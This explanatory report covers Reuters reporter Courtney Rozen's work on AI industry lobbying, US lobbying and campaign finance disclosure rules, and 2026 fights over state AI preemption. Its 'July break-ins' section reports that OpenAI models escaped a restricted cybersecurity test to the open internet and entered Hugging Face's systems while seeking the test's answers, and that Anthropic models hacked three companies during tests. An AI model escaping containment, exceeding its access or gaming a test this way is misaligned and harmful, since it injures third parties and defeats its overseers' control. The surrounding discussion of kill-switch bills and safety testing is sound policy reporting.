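# Courtney Rozen's coverage of AI industry lobbying and spending in Washington

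## Courtney Rozen's career and the public records of political influence

Courtney Rozen is a Washington reporter who covers US technology policy for the news agency Reuters. The beat includes the rules that Congress, the Trump administration and the states write for artificial intelligence, and the companies those rules would bind. AI companies and their executives spend money to shape these rules, mostly by paying lobbyists to talk to officials and by giving to candidates and political groups. Federal law makes both kinds of spending partly public. Lobbyists report to Congress each quarter, and political committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance records. Reporters who write about AI money work largely from those filings, so they can miss spending that the filings leave out.

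### Career

Rozen joined Bloomberg Government, a news service on federal policy, in 2019 to cover the Department of Transportation and transportation policy on Capitol Hill, according to its staff page. She then spent four years as its White House reporter during the Biden administration. In December 2024 she moved to Bloomberg Law, a sister publication, to cover the federal workforce (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg Law taps Rozen to cover government workforce and efficiency*). Roush highlighted her stories on a Justice Department probe into COVID test fraud, a lottery for Venezuelan migrants, and a US civil rights watchdog that had failed women harmed by doctors. After the last of these stories, officials revived their inquiry into a doctor accused of sex discrimination. Bloomberg Government also counts how many organizations lobby on AI, but other reporters produced the counts with known authors.

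Reuters hired Rozen in June 2025 to cover government efficiency (Roush, 2025, *Reuters hires Rozen to cover government efficiency*). She moved to technology policy in February 2026. Roush (2026) reported in *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy* that Rozen would start with social media regulation, AI policy and children's online safety, and was especially interested in the tech industry's relationship with the Trump administration and state governments.

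Rozen's coverage of AI money falls under that last interest and has been only one part of her job. Most of what she posted on Bluesky between March and May 2026 concerned children and social media, including jury verdicts against Meta and Google. In May she linked to a Reuters report that the two companies had turned to the Girl Scouts, *Highlights* magazine and Sesame Street to deflect scrutiny of their effect on children's mental health.

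### The story on the end of DOGE

Rozen's best-known Reuters story predates the technology beat. In November 2025, Rozen reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had disbanded, although its charter ran until July 4, 2026. President Trump had set up the cost-cutting unit in January 2025, and Elon Musk was its first leader.

The story relied mainly on one named official, Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources office. He told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity". The Washington radio station WTOP credited Rozen with breaking the story in its interview with her, *DOGE quietly disbands 8 months ahead of schedule*. She said Kupor's statement mattered because reporters had watched DOGE fizzle out for months, but until then nobody in the administration had said so on the record.

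*Musk’s DOGE ‘doesn’t exist’ anymore with eight months left on charter*, The Independent's version of the story, drew the rest of its information from documents and public records. Documents that Reuters reviewed supported Kupor's account that the personnel office had taken over many of DOGE's functions. A court filing showed that DOGE's acting administrator had also become an adviser at the health department. Agency websites listed other DOGE staff in new posts at the State Department and the Office of Naval Research, and a LinkedIn profile listed another at the White House budget office. The story reported that outside experts could not verify the savings DOGE claimed because the unit had published no detailed accounts. On WTOP, Rozen also would not call the figures true or false.

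The administration disputed the story. The day the news broke, Kupor wrote on X that DOGE might lack centralized leadership but that its principles remained "alive and well" (Ma, 2025, *Elon Musk once called DOGE ‘the chainsaw for bureaucracy’*). The Daily Beast reported that Kupor also complained that Reuters had "spliced" his remarks but did not call the report false, and that Reuters had issued no correction. The White House listed the story on its website, under Rozen's name, in the category "Lie", and cited as evidence $475 million in savings and 78 canceled contracts that DOGE had recently announced.

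Later reporting supports the narrower claim better than the broad one. In December 2025, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still active. In July 2026, a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) counted nearly two dozen people hired or vetted through DOGE who were still in government, though DOGE's website was dormant. Kupor's statement that the central body was gone is consistent with these reports. "Disbanded" is a stronger word, and readers could fairly have taken it to mean that the work had stopped too, although the story itself described where the staff and the work had gone.

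Reporting on the AI industry's lobbying and spending calls for the same kind of check, comparing a company's statements with its filings. The check is limited by what the law requires the company to file.

### Lobbying disclosure

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register with Congress and report quarterly. The U.S. House Clerk's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued jointly with the Secretary of the Senate, explains who has to file. A lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. One person has to meet all three conditions. In the guidance's example, a law firm does not have to register if one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague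 spends 25 percent but contacts nobody.

Registration also depends on spending. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. A company with lobbyists on staff registers once if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. A company that uses only outside lobbyists files no quarterly report, so the outside firms' reports are the only record.

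A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf, on subjects that the Act lists. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, and senior appointees in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered. A company must report the costs of research and preparation for these contacts as well as the contacts themselves. If its chief executive flies in to see a covered official, the company counts the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, even though a chief executive who lobbies only occasionally is not a "lobbyist" and is not named in the report.

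The standard reporting method excludes grassroots lobbying, such as advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives, and lobbying of state officials. This is a serious gap for AI, because much of the dispute is over state AI laws and over preemption, meaning a federal law that would override them. A company may instead report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes both kinds of spending, and it then may not subtract them. Two companies with the same activities can therefore report different totals, so anyone comparing them has to check which method each marked on the form.

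The filing contains a single estimate of the quarter's lobbying costs, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the general issue areas, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each area. The Act does not require filers to divide the total among the issues, so the filing gives no dollar figure for AI or any other issue. Filers also do not have to name the officials they met or state which side of a bill they took.

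Another problem is that adding filings together counts some money twice. A company with its own lobbyists must include in its total all its payments to outside lobbying firms, plus the share of its dues that a trade group (an association that lobbies for many companies) spends on lobbying. The firms and the trade group report that money too.

Suppose that in one quarter an AI company spends $600,000 on its own lobbyists, $200,000 on an outside firm, and $400,000 on dues to a trade group that uses half of them for lobbying. The company reports $600,000 + $200,000 + $200,000, or $1 million. The outside firm reports $200,000 in income from the company. Those two filings add up to $1.2 million, although the company spent only $1 million on lobbying. If the trade group also reports $2 million in lobbying costs, the three filings add up to $3.2 million, but actual spending was $2.8 million, because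 the firm's fee and the lobbying share of the dues each appear twice. If the company listed AI, taxes and immigration as its issues, its filing would look the same whether it spent $100,000 or $900,000 of the million on AI.

When a company files its own report, that total is the one to use, and the accurate wording is that the company spent $1 million on lobbying that included AI. It is harder to tell which companies are behind a trade group's lobbying, because the law treats the association as the client. The group must name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively helps direct it. Even then, the group can usually refer to a list of members on its website instead.

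Lobbyists and the organizations that employ them also file a contribution report twice a year. It covers gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and politicians' own political committees. It also covers donations to presidential libraries and, according to the U.S. House Clerk's *Notices and Announcements*, to presidential inaugural committees.

The filings are fairly reliable about what they cover. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog agency, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. It also compared 160 contribution reports with FEC data and estimated that 7 percent left out at least one gift that the law required them to list. An estimated 22 percent of quarterly reports may have failed to disclose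 properly that a lobbyist had once held a senior government or congressional job. The law does not ask GAO to look for people who should have registered and never did, or to judge whether filers reported all their lobbying, so the audit does not measure how much lobbying goes unreported.

### Campaign finance disclosure

Election money follows separate rules, which depend on who gives and who receives it. The table lists the main rules for the 2026 elections, based on the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* and *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A politically active nonprofit is a group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code.

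| Giver | To a federal candidate | To a super PAC | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Nothing from its own funds; its PAC may usually give $5,000 per election | No limit, but nothing if it is a federal contractor | The gift, in the recipient's FEC reports |
| Executive | $3,500 per election | No limit | The gift, in the recipient's FEC reports |
| Super PAC | Nothing | No limit | Its donors and its spending |
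| Politically active nonprofit | Nothing | No limit | Its political spending, but generally not its donors |

A company's political action committee (PAC) gives away voluntary contributions it has raised, though the FEC allows the company to pay for setting up and running the PAC. The larger sums go through other channels because of two 2010 court decisions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) describes. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend their own money on advertising for or against candidates, provided they do so independently of the campaigns. In *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court then struck down limits on contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures, and those committees became super PACs.

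Federal contractors are the main exception for companies. They may not give to candidates or, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, to super PACs. Their employees and stockholders may still give from their personal assets, according to the FEC's *Employees of Federal Contractors* (2014). The chief executive of an AI company with a federal contract may therefore give a super PAC any amount, but the company may not pay the executive back through a bonus. A reporter who searched FEC records only for company names would miss these gifts.

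Executives can also give more to candidates and parties in total than the $3,500 limit suggests. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the cap on a donor's combined giving, so a donor may give the maximum to any number of candidates. A donor can also give up to $1,063,200 a year to national party committees, including their special accounts for conventions, legal costs and buildings, according to Congressional Research Service figures. In the 2024 federal elections, 300 billionaires and their immediate families contributed more than $3 billion, or 19 percent of the total, according to a New York Times analysis that Rozen shared in March 2026.

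Super PACs are fairly transparent by comparison. A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year becomes a political committee and, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, must register within 10 days. It must then report its spending and name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But a donor can be an organization with donors of its own, so the reports may not name the original source of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

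Politically active nonprofits report their political activity on a schedule to their tax return, which the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* describes as open to the public. Chung (2023) told a House committee that 501(c)(4) groups no longer have to give their donors' names even to the Internal Revenue Service. A nonprofit that pays for independent advertising about candidates must report the spending to the FEC, and a 2018 ruling in *CREW v. FEC* widened the set of donors it has to name. According to *Donor Disclosure* (2018), the ruling forced groups to disclose the original source of some contributions that had previously stayed private. How much election work a politically active nonprofit may do is unsettled after two recent federal court decisions, which Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025) discuss in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty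 Over Political Activity Rules*.

Both kinds of group are active in the fight over AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, favors one federal standard over separate state laws. Public First Action, a politically active nonprofit, backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. An AI company that gives to a super PAC will appear in FEC records under its own name, but if it gives to a nonprofit that passes the money on to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may name only the nonprofit.

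## Bloomberg's reports on AI policy and lobbying, and Rozen's part in them

Rozen was covering the White House for Bloomberg Government when the Biden administration began to write rules for AI. In January 2024, she and MacKenzie Hawkins reported on a plan to make Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud providers identify their foreign customers and tell the government when those customers built certain AI systems. *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate* (Rozen and Hawkins, 2024) described the rule and who would bear the burden, but gave no lobbying or donation figures. The industry campaigned to change the rule over the next three months.

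### The cloud provider rule

Cloud providers rent out computing power, so an AI developer can train a large model without owning the advanced chips it requires. The United States had restricted exports of those chips to China and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, but Chinese firms could still rent computing power from American companies. Rozen and Hawkins wrote that Washington could use the proposed disclosures to "choke off a major avenue" to the data centers that Chinese AI firms needed.

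The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. It combined two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, called for identity checks to address foreign hackers who rent American servers. The second, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, added reports on AI training.

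The identity checks would apply to all foreign customers, whether or not they used AI. A provider would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

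The AI reports applied to far fewer customers. A provider would have to file one when it knew that a deal could let a foreign person train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws. The department planned to set the technical threshold later and suggested that it might depend on the amount of computing used in training. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. The story's opening line, about foreign clients "developing artificial intelligence applications", makes the reporting duty sound wider than it was, since most AI applications do not involve training a large model.

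The department would also have gained the power to ban or restrict accounts from a particular country or held by a particular person, but only after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity or a significant number of people in that country engaged in it. Building an AI model would not have been enough, so Washington would probably have needed another rule to cut off Chinese AI developers in general. Rozen and Hawkins were describing what it could do with the information.

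Rozen and Hawkins reported that Commerce might exempt the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers. The published text was more clearly favorable to the industry on this point, because the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that such subsidiaries would not count as US providers. Several commenters had asked for this when the bureau published an early outline in 2021. After feedback on that outline, the bureau also decided not to require national identification numbers.

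Rozen and Hawkins compared the burden on providers to that of the "know-your-customer" rules, which require banks to check who their clients are. The department estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. The range was wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate covered a core group of providers, many of which already collected similar information, while the high estimate assumed that every company in whole industries of resellers would have to change its procedures. Both estimates included the cost of staff time but not the foreign sales that American providers feared losing.

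### How the industry responded

The only industry argument in the story was American cloud companies' worry that they would lose ground to foreign competitors if allied governments did not impose similar restrictions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment that Bloomberg made outside US business hours.

Companies and trade groups gave fuller answers by the comment deadline of April 29, 2024. The department received 522 submissions, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), compared with 21 on the 2021 outline. Some wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements entirely, and others wanted it to cover fewer products and providers. Akin, a law and lobbying firm, was lobbying for OpenAI at the time.

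Eleven trade groups sent a joint letter, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association published as CCIA (2024). They argued that criminals would give false identities, and that foreign customers would trust American providers less if those providers collected personal data that law enforcement might want. They asked Commerce to move the AI reports into a separate rule and to consider limiting them to "countries of concern". They also called the reports impractical because providers don't have ready access to information about how their customers train AI.

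The US Chamber of Commerce signed that letter and filed its own comment, in which Voci (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind the identity checks. Voci rejected the comparison with banking, arguing that banks follow international standards for checking identity and cloud providers have none. If the checks went ahead, the Chamber wanted lighter duties for small providers and an exemption for customers from allied countries. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft called in its filing for removing "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

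The argument about false identities is strong for hackers, who can rent a server cheaply and abandon it within hours, but weaker for AI training, because a customer who trains a large model rents a great deal of computing power, often for weeks, and the provider has commercial reasons to know who is paying. A shell company could still hide the real buyer, which is presumably why the proposal covered owners as well as account holders. The providers' complaint that they cannot see what customers do with rented machines is harder to answer, because the reporting duty depended on what the providers knew.

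Unlike lobbying disclosure reports, these comments show which changes companies wanted, but they contain no information about what the campaign cost.

### What became of the rule

Akin expected a final rule, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy of the document collected in March 2025, still listed it as neither enacted nor finalized. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order that January, according to Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reports and for the duties on foreign resellers, but the other identity checks rested on the 2021 order. The change of president is enough to explain why the AI reporting requirement was not adopted, so that outcome is poor evidence of the industry's influence.

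The government later returned to the same problem through chip controls. In May 2025 Commerce announced it would rescind another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that without it, no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then made know-your-customer screening of remote users a condition of licenses to export certain chips to China.

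In November 2026 Commerce went further by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This rule is much closer to the outcome that Rozen and Hawkins had described as possible, because it restricts the computing power itself, while the 2024 proposal would mainly have made providers identify and report customers.

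### OpenAI's first lobbyists

Fortune's *Courtney Rozen* page, which collects her Bloomberg work that Fortune republished, lists two stories, the cloud story and one from January 2022 about COVID tests. Only the cloud story is about AI. Fortune republishes only some of Bloomberg's stories, so the page is not a full list of her work. Bloomberg Law also ran two stories in 2024, one on OpenAI's lobbying team and one on a White House meeting with AI executives. Neither story's public preview has a byline, so there is no basis for crediting either to Rozen.

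OpenAI came late to federal lobbying. The outside firm DLA Piper began lobbying for it in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, and Akin followed on November 21, as Bloomberg Law reported from a disclosure filing. Akin's team included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

OpenAI disclosed $340,000 in federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, an increase of 30 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). That implies an earlier figure of only about $260,000. In April 2024, the company hired Chris Lehane, a well-known political and technology strategist.

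OpenAI still spent much less than Google, which spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Meta, which spent a record $7.6 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*. Meta's total was about 22 times OpenAI's, but the gap in AI lobbying alone may have been smaller because Meta and Google also lobby on many other issues. By April 2026 OpenAI was hiring in-house lobbying and policy staff from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

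OpenAI's access to officials did not depend on how much it spent. On September 12, 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a White House meeting about the data centers and other infrastructure that AI needs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Team* (2024) listed the other guests, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Ruth Porat, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman. They met the national security adviser, the energy secretary and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was still considering the cloud rule. The guest list came from a White House statement and would not have appeared in lobbying reports.

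### Bloomberg Government's counts of AI lobbying

Bloomberg Government published its best-known figures on AI lobbying after Rozen had moved to Reuters. Kate Ackley and John Woolley wrote *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). With Ava Mandoli, they added figures for the last quarter of the year in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Oprysko (2026) gives the count for early 2026 in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*.

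| Period | AI-related revenue of lobbying firms | Change from a year earlier | Reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2025 | Almost $92 million | Not given | Ackley and Woolley |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $37.2 million | Up 38% | Ackley, Woolley and Mandoli |
| All of 2025 | Almost $130 million | Not given | Ackley, Woolley and Mandoli |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than $53 million | Up 36% | Oprysko |

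For the 2025 figures, the reporters searched lobbying disclosure reports for a list of keywords and added up the income that outside lobbying firms reported on matching filings. They left out the reports that companies file for their own lobbying. This avoids counting an outside firm's fee twice, but it also omits the millions of dollars that Microsoft, Meta and Google spend on their in-house teams.

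The method also pushes the total up by counting the whole fee from any filing that mentions AI. If a hospital chain paid a firm $60,000 to lobby on Medicare, drug prices and one AI bill, all $60,000 would count. The keyword list is also broad. Besides "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", it includes "robotics", "big data", "internet of things", "self-driving" and "smart glasses".

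The total can therefore grow even when nobody spends more, because a client that has paid the same fee for years is counted once its lobbyist adds AI to the form. This probably happens often. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Ackley and Woolley that if you had done tech policy lobbying, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". Keenan Austin Reed, the chief executive of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in the later story that every client now "has AI embedded". But the rise is too large to be mostly relabeling. Bloomberg Government counted almost $420 million from 2019 through 2025, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. The remaining amount, about $120 million for 2019 through 2022, is less than the total for 2025 alone.

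Some of the money comes from outside the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' music from unlicensed use in AI training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The songwriters' group ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which favors light regulation, also spent $1 million, more than three times what it spent in 2024. The total measures how much interest AI attracts in Washington, and it includes money from opposing sides.

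Lobbying filings do not include all spending. For example, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advises the defense company TurbineOne on how to talk about AI but is not registered to lobby for it, so those fees stay private.

### Why the totals do not form one series

The 2025 figures are consistent, since $37.2 million plus almost $92 million is roughly $129 million, the full-year total. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 conflicts with them. If $53 million was 36 percent more than a year earlier, lobbying firms earned about $39 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2025 ($53 million ÷ 1.36). But Ackley, Woolley and Mandoli called $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 a record, so no earlier quarter in their count can have been higher.

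Rounding does not explain the difference. Even if the true increase was 36.5 percent, revenue for the first quarter of 2025 would be $38.8 million. The earlier count also implies revenue of about $27 million for the last quarter of 2024 ($37.2 million ÷ 1.38). If both counts came from the same series, revenue would have had to rise by more than 40 percent from that quarter to the next and then fall again.

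The most likely explanation is that Bloomberg Government changed its method, perhaps by widening the keyword list. Late or amended filings could also have raised the older figures. Mehlman Consulting, the lobbying firm at the top of the ranking in Oprysko's story, posted a version of the story on its website, but that version contains no note on method or mention of the earlier record, so it does not settle the question.

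The apparent 42 percent rise in AI lobbying in a single quarter, from $37.2 million to $53 million, is probably due in part to differences in how the spending was counted. The yearly increases of 38 and 36 percent are safer to use, provided each compares two quarters counted in the same way.

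## What AI companies lobbied for and disclosed in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Rozen and David Shepardson reported for Reuters on a House draft bill that would block state AI rules. Rozen had been covering technology policy for four months. Much of the industry had wanted such a law since at least early 2025, and Congress had twice declined to pass one.

### The fight over state AI laws

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, which House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Opposition was less solid than that margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter version failed. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress nearly always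 passes it, but the final text left preemption out.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to propose legislation. The White House published a framework for a bill in 2026, and the House draft followed. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026.

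The argument for one federal standard is most persuasive for the largest models. A developer offers the same model in every state, so if California requires a safety measure, the developer will probably adopt it everywhere. California's legislature then in effect makes policy for Texans, who cannot vote it out. If other states set different definitions and deadlines, the developer has to meet all of them, which is harder for start-ups because they have fewer lawyers than Google. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state regulators lack.

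The states reply that Congress has no standard to replace their laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the 2025 ban partly for this reason. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a ban with no federal standard would have ended those duties. Many other state laws cover issues such as deepfakes or AI in hiring, where it matters less that a developer trains a single model for the whole country.

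Their reply is strong against a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, but much weaker against a federal law with duties as strict as California's. The complaint about conflicting rules is also weaker when states copy one another, and New York revised the RAISE Act, its law on large models, to bring it closer to California's. Whether preemption is reasonable therefore depends mostly on what the federal law would require, not on the number of state bills.

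### The July break-ins and the "kill switch" bill

In July 2026 the debate shifted from who should regulate AI to whether anyone could stop a dangerous model. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and on July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test in a restricted environment. They escaped to the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). DW identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released.

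About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems, also during cybersecurity tests. According to a summary of one of Rozen's August stories in an automatically compiled list of her work, Anthropic's models had received internet access by mistake, so they did not have to break out of anything first.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covered the first response in Congress on July 23, the day Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The copy on Lieu's website has no byline, but the compiled list includes The Independent's version of the story, so it is probably Rozen's.

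The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents. The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such technology, Politico (2026) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a "commonsense safeguard", according to MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

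Lieu and Moran had a draft of their bill before OpenAI's disclosure, though Reuters noted that the proposal came days after it. Virtualization Review found that the posted text was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The sponsors cited the incident when they introduced the bill.

A shutdown order would probably have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was running the models itself and presumably could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't say its models were responsible until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Nobody can order a shutdown before knowing which model is involved, and the duty to report incidents is more relevant to that problem. The shutdown power would matter if a company refused to stop a model or no longer could.

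Two other proposals in the story would apply earlier. Six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted companies to give their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. He made that proposal before OpenAI's disclosure and afterwards called the incident "precisely why we need secure testing".

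On August 6, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to get the kill switch bill "across the finish line this year", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). It had not become law by early December. The bill has competition, since members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

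### Voluntary hacking tests

The Trump administration chose voluntary testing instead. On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* that the White House had finalized tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack, and planned to discuss them with the industry the next day. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the company's invitation, and an unnamed source confirmed Anthropic's. Rozen credited The Information, a technology publication, for the news that OpenAI and Google were also invited.

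Rozen's story had few details of the tests because the White House gave few. An official did not immediately tell Rozen which metrics the tests used, how the results would be reported, or whether the public would see any of it. The administration said it had met the deadline in Trump's June 2 executive order but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

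These tests would measure what a model can do, but containment also failed in the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models' hacking skills when the models got into other companies' systems. A government test could show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether its developer can keep it inside a test environment. The government would also need better containment for its own tests than the two companies had.

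The government already had other ways to see models early. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after their release.

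It is unclear how voluntary any of this was. On June 12, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary test.

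### What the companies wanted

Lobbying disclosure reports list the subjects companies lobbied on but not the positions they took, so those positions have to come from the companies' own statements. These statements show disagreements, most clearly over preemption and chip exports.

OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI plans. OpenAI proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on testing in return for a federal law shielding them from state rules on the most advanced models. Meta has also opposed state-level rules, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. The US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, also supported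 the ban. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that regulating AI state by state would bring the industry to a halt.

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that the moratorium was too blunt and called for a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. In September 2025 the company endorsed California's SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both want federal rules eventually, but they disagree about whether states should wait for Congress.

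Accounts of the 2026 filings rarely mention preemption. Axios summarized the companies' reports in each of the first two quarters without mentioning it. Some companies may still have listed preemption bills among their specific issues, and trade groups lobby on the subject for their members.

Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite interests on export controls. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has called for tighter limits. In 2025 they split over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Anthropic favored the bill and, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), lobbied on it. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft, which buys those chips for its data centers and would have gotten them sooner,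 supported it. Congress left the measure out of the same defense bill that omitted preemption.

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Nvidia and rival chipmaker AMD both lobbied on changes to export control rules in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic listed export controls in that quarter and the next, but the meaning of the term probably changed. By the end of June, it could refer to chips for China or to the controls that had taken Anthropic's models off the market.

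The companies' positions on testing were closer together. OpenAI supported a coordinated effort that included the Commerce Department's AI safety experts, according to a summary of another August story by Rozen. Google and Microsoft had agreed to give those experts early access. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards in the second quarter. But accepting voluntary tests does not mean supporting Warner's proposal, which would bar companies from releasing powerful models before submitting them to an intelligence agency.

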